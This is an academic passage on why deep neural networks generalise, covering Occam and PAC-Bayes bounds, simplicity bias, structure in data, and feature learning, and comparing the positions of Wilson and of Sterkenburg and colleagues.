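The Occam bound seems to be a counterexample to the claim that no theorem covers individual functions, because it limits the error of an individual function. It holds for every data distribution, given a fixed language for describing functions. For example, a function with a 1,000-bit description that fits 10,000 examples perfectly has a true error of at most about 7%, even if the world is not simple.

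The proof, however, supports part of the objection. It relies only on the fact that few functions have short descriptions, so the bound would hold equally well in a language that gave short descriptions to functions we would ordinarily call complicated.

Sterkenburg and colleagues argue in a footnote that compression bounds of this kind are tight only if the functions that fit the data are compressible under the chosen prior, which is an assumption about the learning problem. The bound is valid without this assumption, since one can measure the description length after training, but the assumption limits what the bound explains. For example, 10,000 examples with two classes can be labelled in 2^10,000 ways. Functions with descriptions of at most 1,000 bits can produce fewer than 2^1,001 of these labellings, so in any language fixed in advance, fewer than one labelling in 2^8,999 can be reproduced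 exactly by such a short description. The bound explains why a network generalises if its labels are among these, but not why the labels of real data so often come close to having short descriptions in the language that networks favour.

Sterkenburg and colleagues consider several ways to close this gap. One is to assume that the world itself is simple, but they find this assumption too strong, and also find it circular to infer it from the success of machine learning and then use it to explain that success. Part of the explanation may be that the way people collect, select and label data leaves simple patterns for a network to find. Another option is to look for the right assumption in each domain, but this gives up the generality of the classical theory.

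### Structure in the data and learned features

Robert Batterman and James Woodward have proposed an assumption of this more local kind for images. As Sterkenburg and colleagues describe it, they argue that natural images have characteristic statistical patterns, including correlations among many pixels and power laws across scales, which deep networks are well suited to exploit. Evidence from other data also supports looking at each domain separately. Damien Teney and colleagues found that the simplicity bias of ReLU networks is nearly optimal for image classification but unsuitable for some other tasks, such as learning from tables. We would not expect this difference if simplicity alone explained generalisation.

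Wilson accepts that neural networks differ from most other models in an important way because they learn their own representations. Colin Wei and colleagues proved in 2019 that keeping the features fixed, as kernel methods and very wide networks do, can require much more data. They constructed a problem with d inputs that a regularised network can learn from a number of examples proportional to d, while the corresponding tangent kernel needs at least on the order of d² examples. With 1,000 inputs, the kernel needs at least about 1,000 times as many examples, ignoring constants.

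This suggests that a theory of generalisation has to describe the features a network learns, because a prior over random networks cannot contain them. But a network can change its internal representations a great deal in ways that do not help on new data. Niclas Göring and others argued in 2025 that existing theories of feature learning mostly measure how strongly features change, rather than how good they are for the task. In their later experiments with house numbers, worse representations raised the test error, which fits this distinction.

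### Where the answers conflict and where they agree

Experiments disagree most clearly about how much gradient descent contributes. Chiang and colleagues consider its bias secondary, while Peleg and Hein find it responsible for the benefit of width. Except in studies that estimate volumes by other methods, random solutions and those from SGD have been compared directly only for small networks and at most a few hundred training images. Pakman and colleagues report that one of the volume studies, which used larger data sets, mostly found random solutions at least as good as those from SGD. Nobody has measured how much each source of bias contributes in networks of practical size.

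Wilson agrees with Sterkenburg and colleagues on the mathematics of the bounds but disagrees with them about what an explanation requires. Wilson considers it enough that a network fits its data, that a prior favours the function it found, and that a theorem then limits the error. Sterkenburg and colleagues also want to know why that prior suits the data. Wilson points to evidence that real data tend to have low complexity, but this itself needs an explanation.

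Wilson's position also conflicts, in part, with the view that feature learning is central. Linear models and Gaussian processes reproduce benign overfitting and double descent, so these phenomena do not require learned features. But these models do not match the accuracy of deep networks on every task, and learned features could matter where they fall short.

The biases of the architecture and the optimiser are compatible explanations of generalisation. The architecture determines how much of the weight space each function occupies, and gradient descent determines which parts of that space training reaches. A PAC-Bayes bound can account for both, because its prior can be the distribution of networks that the same algorithm produces when trained on separate data. This prior also reflects any features learned from those data.
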